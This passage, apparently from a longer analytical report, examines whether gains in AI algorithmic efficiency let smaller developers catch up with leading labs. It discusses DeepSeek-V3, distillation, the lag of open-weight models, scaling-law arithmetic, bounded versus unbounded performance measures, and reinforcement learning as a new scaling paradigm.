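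*Secrecy about methods* delays other developers, who have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or discover them independently. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. In the table, learning new methods a year late sets the other developers back exactly a year. This delay matters less than the difference in budgets, unless the secret methods are unusually valuable. Some large companies also design their own chips, which can give them cheaper compute.

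*Access to other people's models* changes the result most. Some developers let anyone download a model's parameters, also called its weights. Others sell access over the internet, and a thief could steal the weights. In the last row, the individual gets X four months after the leader instead of more than eight years after. This is because a developer with a large budget chose to release its work, not because training became cheaper. The individual still has to pay to run the model.

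### What better performance is worth

The same improvement in performance can be worth much more to one company than to another. Tucker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that raises user engagement by 5%, which brings in far more revenue for a company with many users. They expect companies with a lot of data to have more customers and products too, partly because those customers and products made AI worth investing in.

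In markets where customers all choose the best product, an improvement available to every company leaves the same company in front. In other markets, a product has little value until it reaches a threshold. People won't buy a self-driving car that isn't safe enough, for example, so an improvement that takes only one or two companies over the threshold can concentrate the market. Tucker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies with the most data may gain more from data efficiency, even though it lets others catch up to any given level of performance. They don't estimate how large these effects are.

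### What developers do with the savings

The performance effect assumes that a developer keeps spending the same amount. A leading developer could instead train a model as good as its current one for less and keep the savings. Others would then catch up, and better algorithms would mainly change who can reach the existing level. So in practice, efficiency could change only who benefits, even if the methods also make better performance possible.

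Amodei holds that AI companies put all the savings from more efficient training into better models, and typically spend more on top, up to what they can afford. Meanwhile, the price of a model of any given quality falls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost users about a tenth as much.

Epoch AI made a similar argument in an essay on DeepSeek and specified that it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch towards something when it becomes relatively cheaper. In the standard model with a constant elasticity σ, a tenfold fall in the price of AI multiplies the ratio of AI spending to other spending by 10^(σ−1). If σ is 2, the ratio rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it falls by about two thirds, because people buy more AI but not enough to make up for the lower price.

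Spending on computers has both risen and fallen as a share of the US economy while computation became cheaper. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers still grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, and then declined. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets became saturated, since someone who already has a phone gains little from a second one, however cheap it is.

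The same could happen with AI. If nearly everyone had a chatbot good enough for routine tasks, halving the compute it needed would mostly reduce total compute use. Epoch AI thinks such a drop is unlikely soon because AI might come to do a large share of human work. Wages make up about 60% of US output and spending on computing hardware about 0.6%, so hardware spending could grow about a hundredfold before it matched wages.

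Epoch AI reports that investment in AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were becoming much more efficient. Efficiency therefore doesn't always lower spending, but this doesn't show that it caused the rise. Investors may have responded to what the models could do, and would perhaps have paid for larger runs anyway. The evidence also comes from a period when people kept finding new uses for better models, so it is a weak guide to what companies would do if that stopped.

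### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, seemed to show that a developer with few resources could match the leaders. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about eleven times as many, on more powerful H100 chips. Epoch AI's essay rates V3 at least as highly as Llama 3.1 405B.

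Amodei argues that this was an ordinary step in an existing trend. He compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and reasons as follows:

1. The compute needed for a given performance falls by about 4x a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as those two should have cost 3 to 4 times less than they did.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than they were. Amodei puts the difference at a factor of about 2 in compute, which he considers generous to DeepSeek.
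3. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it cost about 8 times less.

DeepSeek reported that V3's training run cost about $6 million. By this reasoning, V3 beat the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $48 million. Amodei says Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so he concludes that V3 was on trend at best. He runs a competing company, did not disclose the exact cost, and chose the factor of 2 himself.

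Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, allow a rough independent check. V3 scored 133 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Twenty-one months earlier, the original GPT-4 scored 126 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6.4 times as much. If the index is proportional to the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the extra seven points are equivalent to roughly another factor of 6 in compute. The total gain is then about 40x, or 8x a year, which is faster than Amodei's 4x but close to the 6x that Ho and colleagues estimated. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and with no difference in score the rate would be just under 3x a year. These figures therefore give no strong reason to call V3 a break from an already fast trend.

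The comparison with Llama makes V3 look more exceptional because Llama 3.1 405B used a lot of compute for its level of performance. It came out only five months before V3, and a trend of 4x a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of less than two in that time. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, while V3 uses a mixture of experts. Much of the elevenfold difference probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design and from other engineering improvements that Meta had not made.

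DeepSeek was also not a small developer in terms of resources. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. He guesses that this was within a factor of 2 or 3 of what the major US companies had. The $6 million covers one training run but not the research that led to it. A company with only $6 million could not have produced V3, although it could download the finished model.

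The methods behind V3 are useful to larger companies too. According to Epoch AI's essay, V3's main innovations should improve performance even in training runs of unprecedented size, and Josephson adds that the most important ones work best at large scale. Amodei predicted that US companies would apply any of these methods they had not already discovered to training runs costing billions of dollars.

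### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with much less compute can compete with the leaders. It reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a method cuts the compute that both sides need by a factor of five, a tenfold gap remains tenfold, so closing the gap takes a method that helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leader.

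The first possibility is that companies short of compute invent better methods faster than the leaders do. They have a strong reason to look for savings, and they can take risks that would be expensive in a very large run. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a shortage slows research as well as training. Leading companies can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI suspects that the leaders are better placed to invent new methods, noting that OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models, modern language models based on the Transformer, and the work on scaling laws.

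The second possibility is to copy the leaders' methods. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, an academic team that knew only the outline of how it worked had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a very speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

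Leaders can copy too, though, and this is especially easy when others publish their models and methods. A company that learns about a method on the day of a rival's release still has to train its own model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't let them avoid doing research.

The third possibility is to train on a stronger model's outputs, as in distillation. This helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders have no stronger model to learn from. In Tucker and colleagues' terms, it resembles adding a fixed stock of good data that is worth little to anyone who already has something better.

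DeepSeek trained smaller "student" models on outputs from its reasoning model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, R1 scored 97.3%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%, and a student with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. The smallest student fell much further behind on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, where it scored 28.9% and R1 scored 79.8%.

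The amount of data needed is small. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. (Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs.)

Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it describes as weak, that training on stronger models' outputs can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably can't close it. The savings are enormous on some benchmarks but much smaller across a broad range of abilities, and a model trained this way may look better on tests than it is in general use. Leading developers could also restrict access to their best models, depriving followers of their most useful source of savings.

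### How far behind open models are

Another measure of access is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. Its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher estimated score. The gap in scores was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5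 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI mentions evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Closed companies may also hold back their best models. The newsletter Interconnects says the lag on the same index has stayed between about three and seven months since R1, but objects that such indexes test models in simple, standardised setups, without the particular software tools that developers train coding models to work in.

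Four months is surprisingly short if the followers have a tenth of the leaders' compute. If everyone's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a developer with 1/R of the leader's effective compute is ln(R)/ln(G) years behind. At Ord's rates, G is 12 and a tenfold gap corresponds to 11 months. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.3x, and a six-month lag to 3.5x. The followers therefore seem to be making up a factor of about 3 or 4, roughly the gain Epoch AI expects from training on stronger models' outputs. This estimate is sensitive to the growth rates. If algorithms improved 10x a year, a four-month lag would correspond to a 3.4x gap, leaving less to explain.

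A comparison of individual models supports this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about eleven times as much, although its compute figure is speculative. No estimate of efficiency progress at the frontier is close to elevenfold in half a year. Moonshot probably needed less compute partly because it could follow an approach that others had already found, and GPT-5 may also have used more compute than its score required.

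Newer open models may have changed this since May. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had made closed models commercially successful. By contrast, they think no one used R1 for economically valuable work. If they are right, open models are now good enough for such work, which could matter more to users than a month's change in the lag.

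Open models can lag only briefly behind closed ones even if small developers train much less well than large ones, because some open models come from large companies such as Alibaba. The lag also depends on which companies decide to publish their models. Meta, for example, argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones.

### Small new models and large old ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, since small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.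 She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay on rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute.

The smaller models in these pairs are also newer. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Falcon 180B in 2023, while Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B both came out in 2024. The comparisons therefore show that a small model can now reach a level that once took a much larger one, which greatly widens access to that level of performance. They don't show what a large model would achieve with the newer methods and data, and we would need to know that to conclude that scale has stopped helping.

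The number of parameters is also a poor guide to training compute, because a developer can train a small model on far more text. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's Gemma 2 9B, from June 2024, scores 120 on the capabilities index, and Falcon-40B, from March 2023, scores 104. Gemma has less than a quarter of Falcon's parameters but took 1.8 times as much compute to train. Gemma also beats Llama 2-70B, which scores 113. It has about an eighth of Llama's parameters but took about half as much compute to train.

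Leading companies have made their models smaller too, so a small model may come from a large developer. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models at the end of 2024 had about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4.

A fairer test would compare models from the same period that used different amounts of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of open models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score exceeded by only the top 2% of models at each level of compute. They counted the compute used to train the original model on text, but measured scores after any further training by developers.

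These near-best scores rose consistently with compute. Before further training, a larger model quite often scored below a smaller one, so Hooker is right that more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. But more compute does seem to raise the level that good developers can reach, which matters more for whether leaders still benefit from scale.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the relationship changed over time by fitting it to one period and checking it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, newer models exceeded the old boundary about as often as expected, but on difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept moving up. The four stable results don't rule out rapid progress in algorithms, which should raise the score at any given compute, because most of the periods lasted only three months. At 3x a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of only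 1.3 in three months, which the test could easily miss.

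## Whether diminishing returns close the gap

A leading developer can keep improving and still lose most of its lead if everyone is approaching the same limit. Suppose a small developer trains with C_S operations and a large one with C_L, and both adopt a method with a compute multiplier of m. On the curve L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), their excess losses become K·(mC_S)^(−γ) and K·(mC_L)^(−γ). Dividing the first by the second cancels m:

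ratio of excess losses = (C_L/C_S)^γ

Subtracting the second from the first does not:

difference in loss = m^(−γ)·K·(C_S^(−γ) − C_L^(−γ))

Multiplying every developer's effective compute by the same factor leaves the ratio of their effective compute unchanged but shrinks the difference in their loss. The table shows this for developers with 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, using the same curve as before (K = 1070, γ = 0.155, E = 1.7).

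| Shared compute multiplier | Small developer's excess loss | Large developer's excess loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.143 | 0.452 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.291 | 0.070 | 0.221 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.204 | 0.049 | 0.155 | 4.2 |

Whether the gap closes depends on whether it is measured as the difference between the two losses or as the ratio of their heights above the floor. If the multiplier grows with compute, the ratio moves in the large developer's favour. The difference is easier to measure because the floor cancels out, whereas the ratio is very sensitive to the floor. With the same losses as in the first row but a floor of 1.82, as in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the ratio would be about 21.

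### A fixed budget against a growing one

To argue for convergence in *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Every year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, so the effective compute of the developer whose budget stays fixed grows 3.92x. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14x. The 3.57 comes from dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by the 1.4x gain from hardware.

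Both developers begin with an excess loss of 0.85. After t years, the difference between them is

0.85·(3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The small developer removes 19% of its remaining excess loss each year and the leader removes 34%. The leader pulls ahead at first, but it soon has little excess loss left to remove. The difference between their excess losses peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending $70,000. By year 10 the difference has fallen to 0.09, although the leader is spending about $340 million and the small developer is still spending $1,000. The ratio of the small developer's excess loss to the leader's, however, rises by 22% a year and reaches 7.2 by year 10.

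The time of the peak is

t = ln(ln 14/ln 3.92)/(γ·ln 3.57)

The scaling exponent γ appears only in the formula's denominator, so a lower exponent delays the peak. With the exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues' older work, the formula gives 9.1 years (Gundlach and colleagues say about 10). With the 0.093 found in the small Transformer experiments, it gives 5.6 years. The exponent does not affect the peak's relative size, so the peak is 24% of the starting excess loss in both cases.

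When the leaders' advantage over a fixed budget peaks depends on when that budget was last enough to train a leading model. Under the model's assumptions, $1,000 was last enough in 2017. GPT-2 cost an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over a budget of that size should have peaked in the early to mid 2020s. A developer whose budget has only recently become too small should expect to fall further behind before catching up.

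Growth in the leader's spending matters little. If its spending stopped growing after five years, the leader would have about 580 times less compute in year 10 than if growth had continued, but the difference in loss between the two developers would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. Shared progress in chips and algorithms matters much more. Without it, the small developer's excess loss would stay at 0.85, and the difference would grow towards that number. Convergence in this model requires both diminishing returns and efficiency gains that reach everyone.

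The gap closes faster for people who only want to run models that others have trained. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, and treat this as letting a user with a fixed budget run a model nine times larger every year. Training a model nine times larger in the recommended way takes 81 times the compute, because the amount of training text also grows ninefold. The user therefore gains on the leader, whose effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, until the user can afford to run the best model available.

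The evidence from real models is mixed. On a public leaderboard, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged quickly with the best models overall. For training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had no compute figures, so they used the number of parameters instead. The gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the result inconclusive. It could still fit their theoretical model of training, which allows the gap to grow for years before it shrinks. Models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, and the predicted peak in their gap is around 2027. But the largest gap observed on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, came in 2023–2024, which the theoretical model did not predict. The data are too sparse to do much to confirm or refute a theory that allows such a long delay.

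It is also unclear whether a difference of 0.09 in loss is small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer, who knows the probabilities that both models assign, needs to tell which model predicts it better. With a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. This rises from 13 tokens when the difference peaks to 30 in year 10. They take the rise as a sign that the models are becoming harder to tell apart, which is true, but 30 tokens is still only about a sentence of text.

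### Measures that converge and measures that don't

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asked which measures of performance behave like loss. (All three of the people behind *Meek Models* took part.) Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, and assume that it changes smoothly and never falls as compute grows. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor b, both above 1. They call a measure "meek" if, for any such a and b and any starting compute C₀,

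P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise the measure is "mighty", which means that some lasting gap remains. The gap may grow without limit or settle at a constant.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), given a technical condition that rules out erratic growth. This boundary comes from taking the logarithm of each developer's effective compute twice. After the first logarithm, the two values grow in proportion to t·log b and t·log a, so the difference between them keeps growing but their ratio settles at log b/log a. The second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, which is 0.66 for the growth rates in the previous example.

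That is extremely slow growth. With natural logarithms, log(log C) rises by only 0.4 between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ FLOP. In practice, almost any useful measure without a ceiling will leave the leader with a lasting advantage.

- *Loss* is meek. It can't fall below the floor, so its negative has an upper limit.
- *A test score* from 0 to 100 is meek for the same reason.
- *The length of task* that a model can complete is mighty if it keeps growing as a power of compute, as the limited evidence so far suggests.

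The same ability can be meek or mighty depending on how it is measured. A model's error rate ε on a test can't fall below zero, so accuracy is meek. But log(1/ε), which counts the nines in a reliability of 99% or 99.9%, has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours, wants each batch to be right, and will eventually find little difference between models. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep benefiting from larger models.

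Neither rule predicts when the gap will close. On any meek measure where the developers start level, the gap grows before it shrinks, and it can keep growing for a long time. Convergence on a bounded measure also reveals very little about the developers, since any two whose compute kept growing would converge. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge both points. They add that secrecy could slow the smaller developer's progress, but that the smaller developer would still converge with the larger one on a meek measure as long as it had some steady exponential improvement.

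### From loss to finished tasks

To explain why test scores follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, Fogelson and colleagues use a simple link between loss and accuracy, which builds on earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues. If a model's excess loss is x, it produces each correct token with a probability of roughly e^(−x). If an answer needs T tokens and they must all be right, then

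accuracy = e^(−xT)

Applying this to the two developers in *Meek Models* shows how much the measure matters. The table assumes answers of ten tokens.

| Year | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Ratio of excess losses | Small developer's accuracy | Leader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7.2 | 36% | 87% |
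| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 19 | 70% | 98% |

The gap in accuracy peaks at 52 percentage points around year 9, when the difference in loss has already fallen to about half its peak. For answers of a hundred tokens, the accuracy gap would peak at more than 80 points after about 16 years. Even in year 15, when the difference in loss is tiny, the small developer makes 16 times as many errors on the ten-token answers.

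These numbers are only illustrative. Most answers can be worded in many ways, so a less predictable token is often not a mistake, and average loss on web text differs from loss on test questions. But the delay is worth taking seriously, because Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar one when they fitted MMLU scores to loss and then required several correct answers in a row. The more answers a task needed, the longer the leader kept an advantage. However, the largest gap shrank, because no model in their data scored above 80%, and the chance of getting five answers right at that rate is 33%.

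Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied tasks made of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is therefore

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. A model that gets 99.9% right has about the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can do tasks ten times as long.

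When errors are rare, H is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. If that error rate is proportional to excess loss, the ratio of two developers' task lengths is the inverse of the ratio of their excess losses, which a shared multiplier does not change. If the model of the developer with 10²¹ FLOP can complete 100 steps, the model of the developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can complete about 417. A tenfold multiplier for both raises these figures to 143 and 596. The large developer's lead grows from 317 steps to 453, while its lead in loss shrinks from 0.45 to 0.32.

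The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that models never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models lasted much longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. But each family had only three or four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law.

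Accuracy also fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reason before they answer did not. The best of these reasoning models in 2025, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, carried out 432. The simple formula therefore predicts exact task lengths poorly, but the experiment supports its main implication, that models that look equal on a single step can perform very differently over many steps.

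Fogelson and colleagues compare the two kinds of measure using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. They take METR's 2025 estimate that this length doubles every seven months and assume that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Both developers start level at GPT-4 in March 2023. Under these assumptions, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 3 points by early 2033. Over that period, the leader's task length grows from about 7 hours to 14,000 hours, and the smaller developer's grows from 1 hour to 67 hours. Fogelson and colleagues describe these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

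### Tests with a maximum score

Top scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, are now close to the maximum. Experts with PhDs score 65%. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, scores 95.3%, a difference of about two questions. Someone who only needs answers to questions like these has little reason to care which of the two models they use.

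A ceiling of this kind weakens the performance effect for leaders, who have no room left to improve, while the access effect lets others catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so later progress on that task has made little difference. The ceiling can also come from how the technology is used. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words.

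Even then, the leaders may keep their customers. They can build models into products that people already use, which makes switching inconvenient, or use their early profits to lower their costs. Pilz and colleagues treat this as an advantage that outlasts the lead in performance.

However, ability can often keep improving after test scores level off. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits MMLU-Pro scores with a curve that levels off near 95%, and calculates that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 points. But any score with a maximum has to flatten as it approaches that maximum. A rise from 90% to 92% is only 2 points, but it removes a fifth of the errors. The blog post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* suggests using the phrase only for results worse than the known power laws predict, which would exclude flattening caused by a test running out of difficult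 questions.

Evaluators replace a test once models score near its maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1 of the company's index, and GPQA Diamond is not among them. Even tests designed to last can reach this point. OpenAI claims in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A gap that closes on one test may therefore reopen on its replacement.

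Comparisons of open and closed models show this pattern. Cloutier and colleagues scored the models of each period on tests from that period. Among the early models, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5, but OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models. In August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview came out, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had caught up with o1 on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

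Epoch AI's capabilities index has no fixed maximum, and on that scale the gap has not shrunk. Epoch AI put it at about 7 points in October 2025 and at 8 in the first months of 2026. The delay can also be longer for particular abilities than for the index as a whole. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks and about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests, and Interconnects notes that a few benchmarks on which open and closed models differ sharply have a huge effect on the overall gap reported by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body.

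Open models are an imperfect test of the theory, since some come from large companies and some learned from closed models' outputs. Small models are no better a test. The programmer Simon Willison reported in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of a 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on Artificial Analysis' index. But parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, as in Hooker's examples.

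### Contests and thresholds

In some activities, people get nothing for being nearly as good as a rival. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where the trader with a slightly faster algorithm makes the profit, and law, where one side's argument has to beat the other's. They expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even if their models are only marginally better.

Games show how a shared improvement can leave a contest unchanged. In a standard model, a player with strength s₁ beats one with strength s₂ with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Fogelson and colleagues compare strength to the number of lottery tickets a player holds. In studies of Hex and Connect Four, strength grew as a power of training compute. A shared compute multiplier then raises both players' strength by the same factor, which cancels out of the formula. A player four times as strong as its rival wins 80% of games both before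 and after the improvement. If its compute keeps growing faster than the rival's, its win rate rises towards 100%.

Extra compute can stop mattering when the opponent doesn't improve. A chess program on a cheap smartphone can now defeat the human world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people has no use for a stronger one. The advantage from extra compute may also be limited when programs play each other. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that it helps less as players approach perfect play.

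Capability thresholds can favour either the largest developers or smaller ones. The largest developers are the first to gain an ability that appears abruptly, as in the Capability X example from Pilz and colleagues. Three-digit addition appeared this way in earlier language models. Their advantage in that ability ends once smaller developers reach the same level. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the same applies to dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. If most of the harm becomes possible at a fixed level, restricting compute only delays when many developers reach it.

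CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an early example of the trade-off in 2023. Its estimates implied that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. Spending $1 billion would raise it to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. Those returns look very poor. Better ways of using existing models had already beaten the predicted scores. But CSET noted that a relatively small improvement might give a model a valuable or risky ability.

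Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in overall loss may hide large differences in ability, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model that can't do arithmetic gives equal probability to a hundred numbers. Its loss on those tokens is ln(100), or about 4.6. If the model learns to add, that loss falls to nearly zero, but its average loss over all tokens falls by less than 0.005.

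### How close to the floor is close enough?

The argument that efficiency only changes who benefits has a third premise, which is that the largest developers are already so close to the floor that a further multiplier barely lowers their loss. This is reasonable on the published curves, where a tenfold multiplier lowers the loss of a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP by only about 0.04. But the argument also depends on a model's usefulness rising in proportion to the fall in its loss.

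That assumption is roughly right for tasks that the leaders' models already do well enough, such as answering the questions in GPQA Diamond. It is wrong for long tasks if errors per step fall in proportion to excess loss. The 0.04 would then remove 30% of the errors and let the leader's model complete tasks that are 43% longer. A small developer would get the same percentage gain, so neither would gain on the other. Since the tasks that companies most want to automate often take many steps, the third premise gives little reason to expect the leaders to lose interest in better algorithms.

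The premise is stronger when the training data are fixed. In the formula for task length, errors can fall towards zero, but when data are limited, extra compute can't remove all of the avoidable loss. For two models trained on a trillion tokens, one with 10 billion parameters and one with a trillion, the 2022 constants give losses of 0.34 and 0.21 above the unpredictability of the text, including the penalty for limited data. The ratio between them is 1.6. If a tenfold multiplier lets both developers train models ten times larger on the same text, the losses fall to 0.25 and 0.19 and the ratio falls to 1.3, approaching 1 with still more compute.

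Task length would then also have a ceiling, and the small developer would catch up by either measure. This requires the second premise as well as the third, so methods would have to keep saving compute without learning more from each token. If they also became more data-efficient, the ceiling on task length would rise, and the leader would gain proportionally more because less of its remaining error is due to model size.

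## When the thing being scaled changes

The argument that efficiency only changes who benefits assumes, as its fourth premise, that developers keep scaling the same thing. This stopped being true in 2024, when AI companies began to scale up reinforcement learning as well as training on text. A leading company with little left to gain on the curve for text training could then start on the curve for reinforcement learning.

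### What counts as a paradigm shift

Amodei says the paradigm shifts when the thing being scaled changes somewhat, or when developers add a new type of scaling. A stricter definition, based on the graph's horizontal axis, is that the paradigm shifts when developers start to increase an input they used to keep fixed or close to zero. Under this definition, a better way of using the inputs they were already increasing only changes the old curve.

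By this definition, the move from LSTMs to Transformers was not a paradigm shift. Developers increased parameters, text and compute before and after it, and measured the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues could therefore express the gain as a multiplier of LSTM compute, even though the multiplier grew with scale.

Ensembles are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues increased the number of copies of a model from one to several, which adds a new input. But the copies learn from the same text in the same way as a single model, and both methods can be plotted on a graph of loss against total training compute, where ensembling has a lower floor. Ensembling counts as a new curve if loss is plotted against the number of copies instead.

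Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the clearest case. Until 2023, companies mainly scaled training on text and did little other training afterwards. Now a model's score depends on both the compute used to train it on text and the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Even here, someone could put total training compute on the axis and call reasoning training a more efficient method. Anson Ho and Arden Berg do roughly this in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute (the compute spent on text). From the curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9x as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the GPQA Diamond science questions.

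Ho and Berg note that for very large gains, the equivalent pretraining run may be impossible because there isn't enough text for it. One could call a change a new paradigm when no amount of the old scaling could match it. Ensembling on fixed text would then count as a new paradigm too, so the two tests classify this middle case differently.

### Learning from attempts instead of from text

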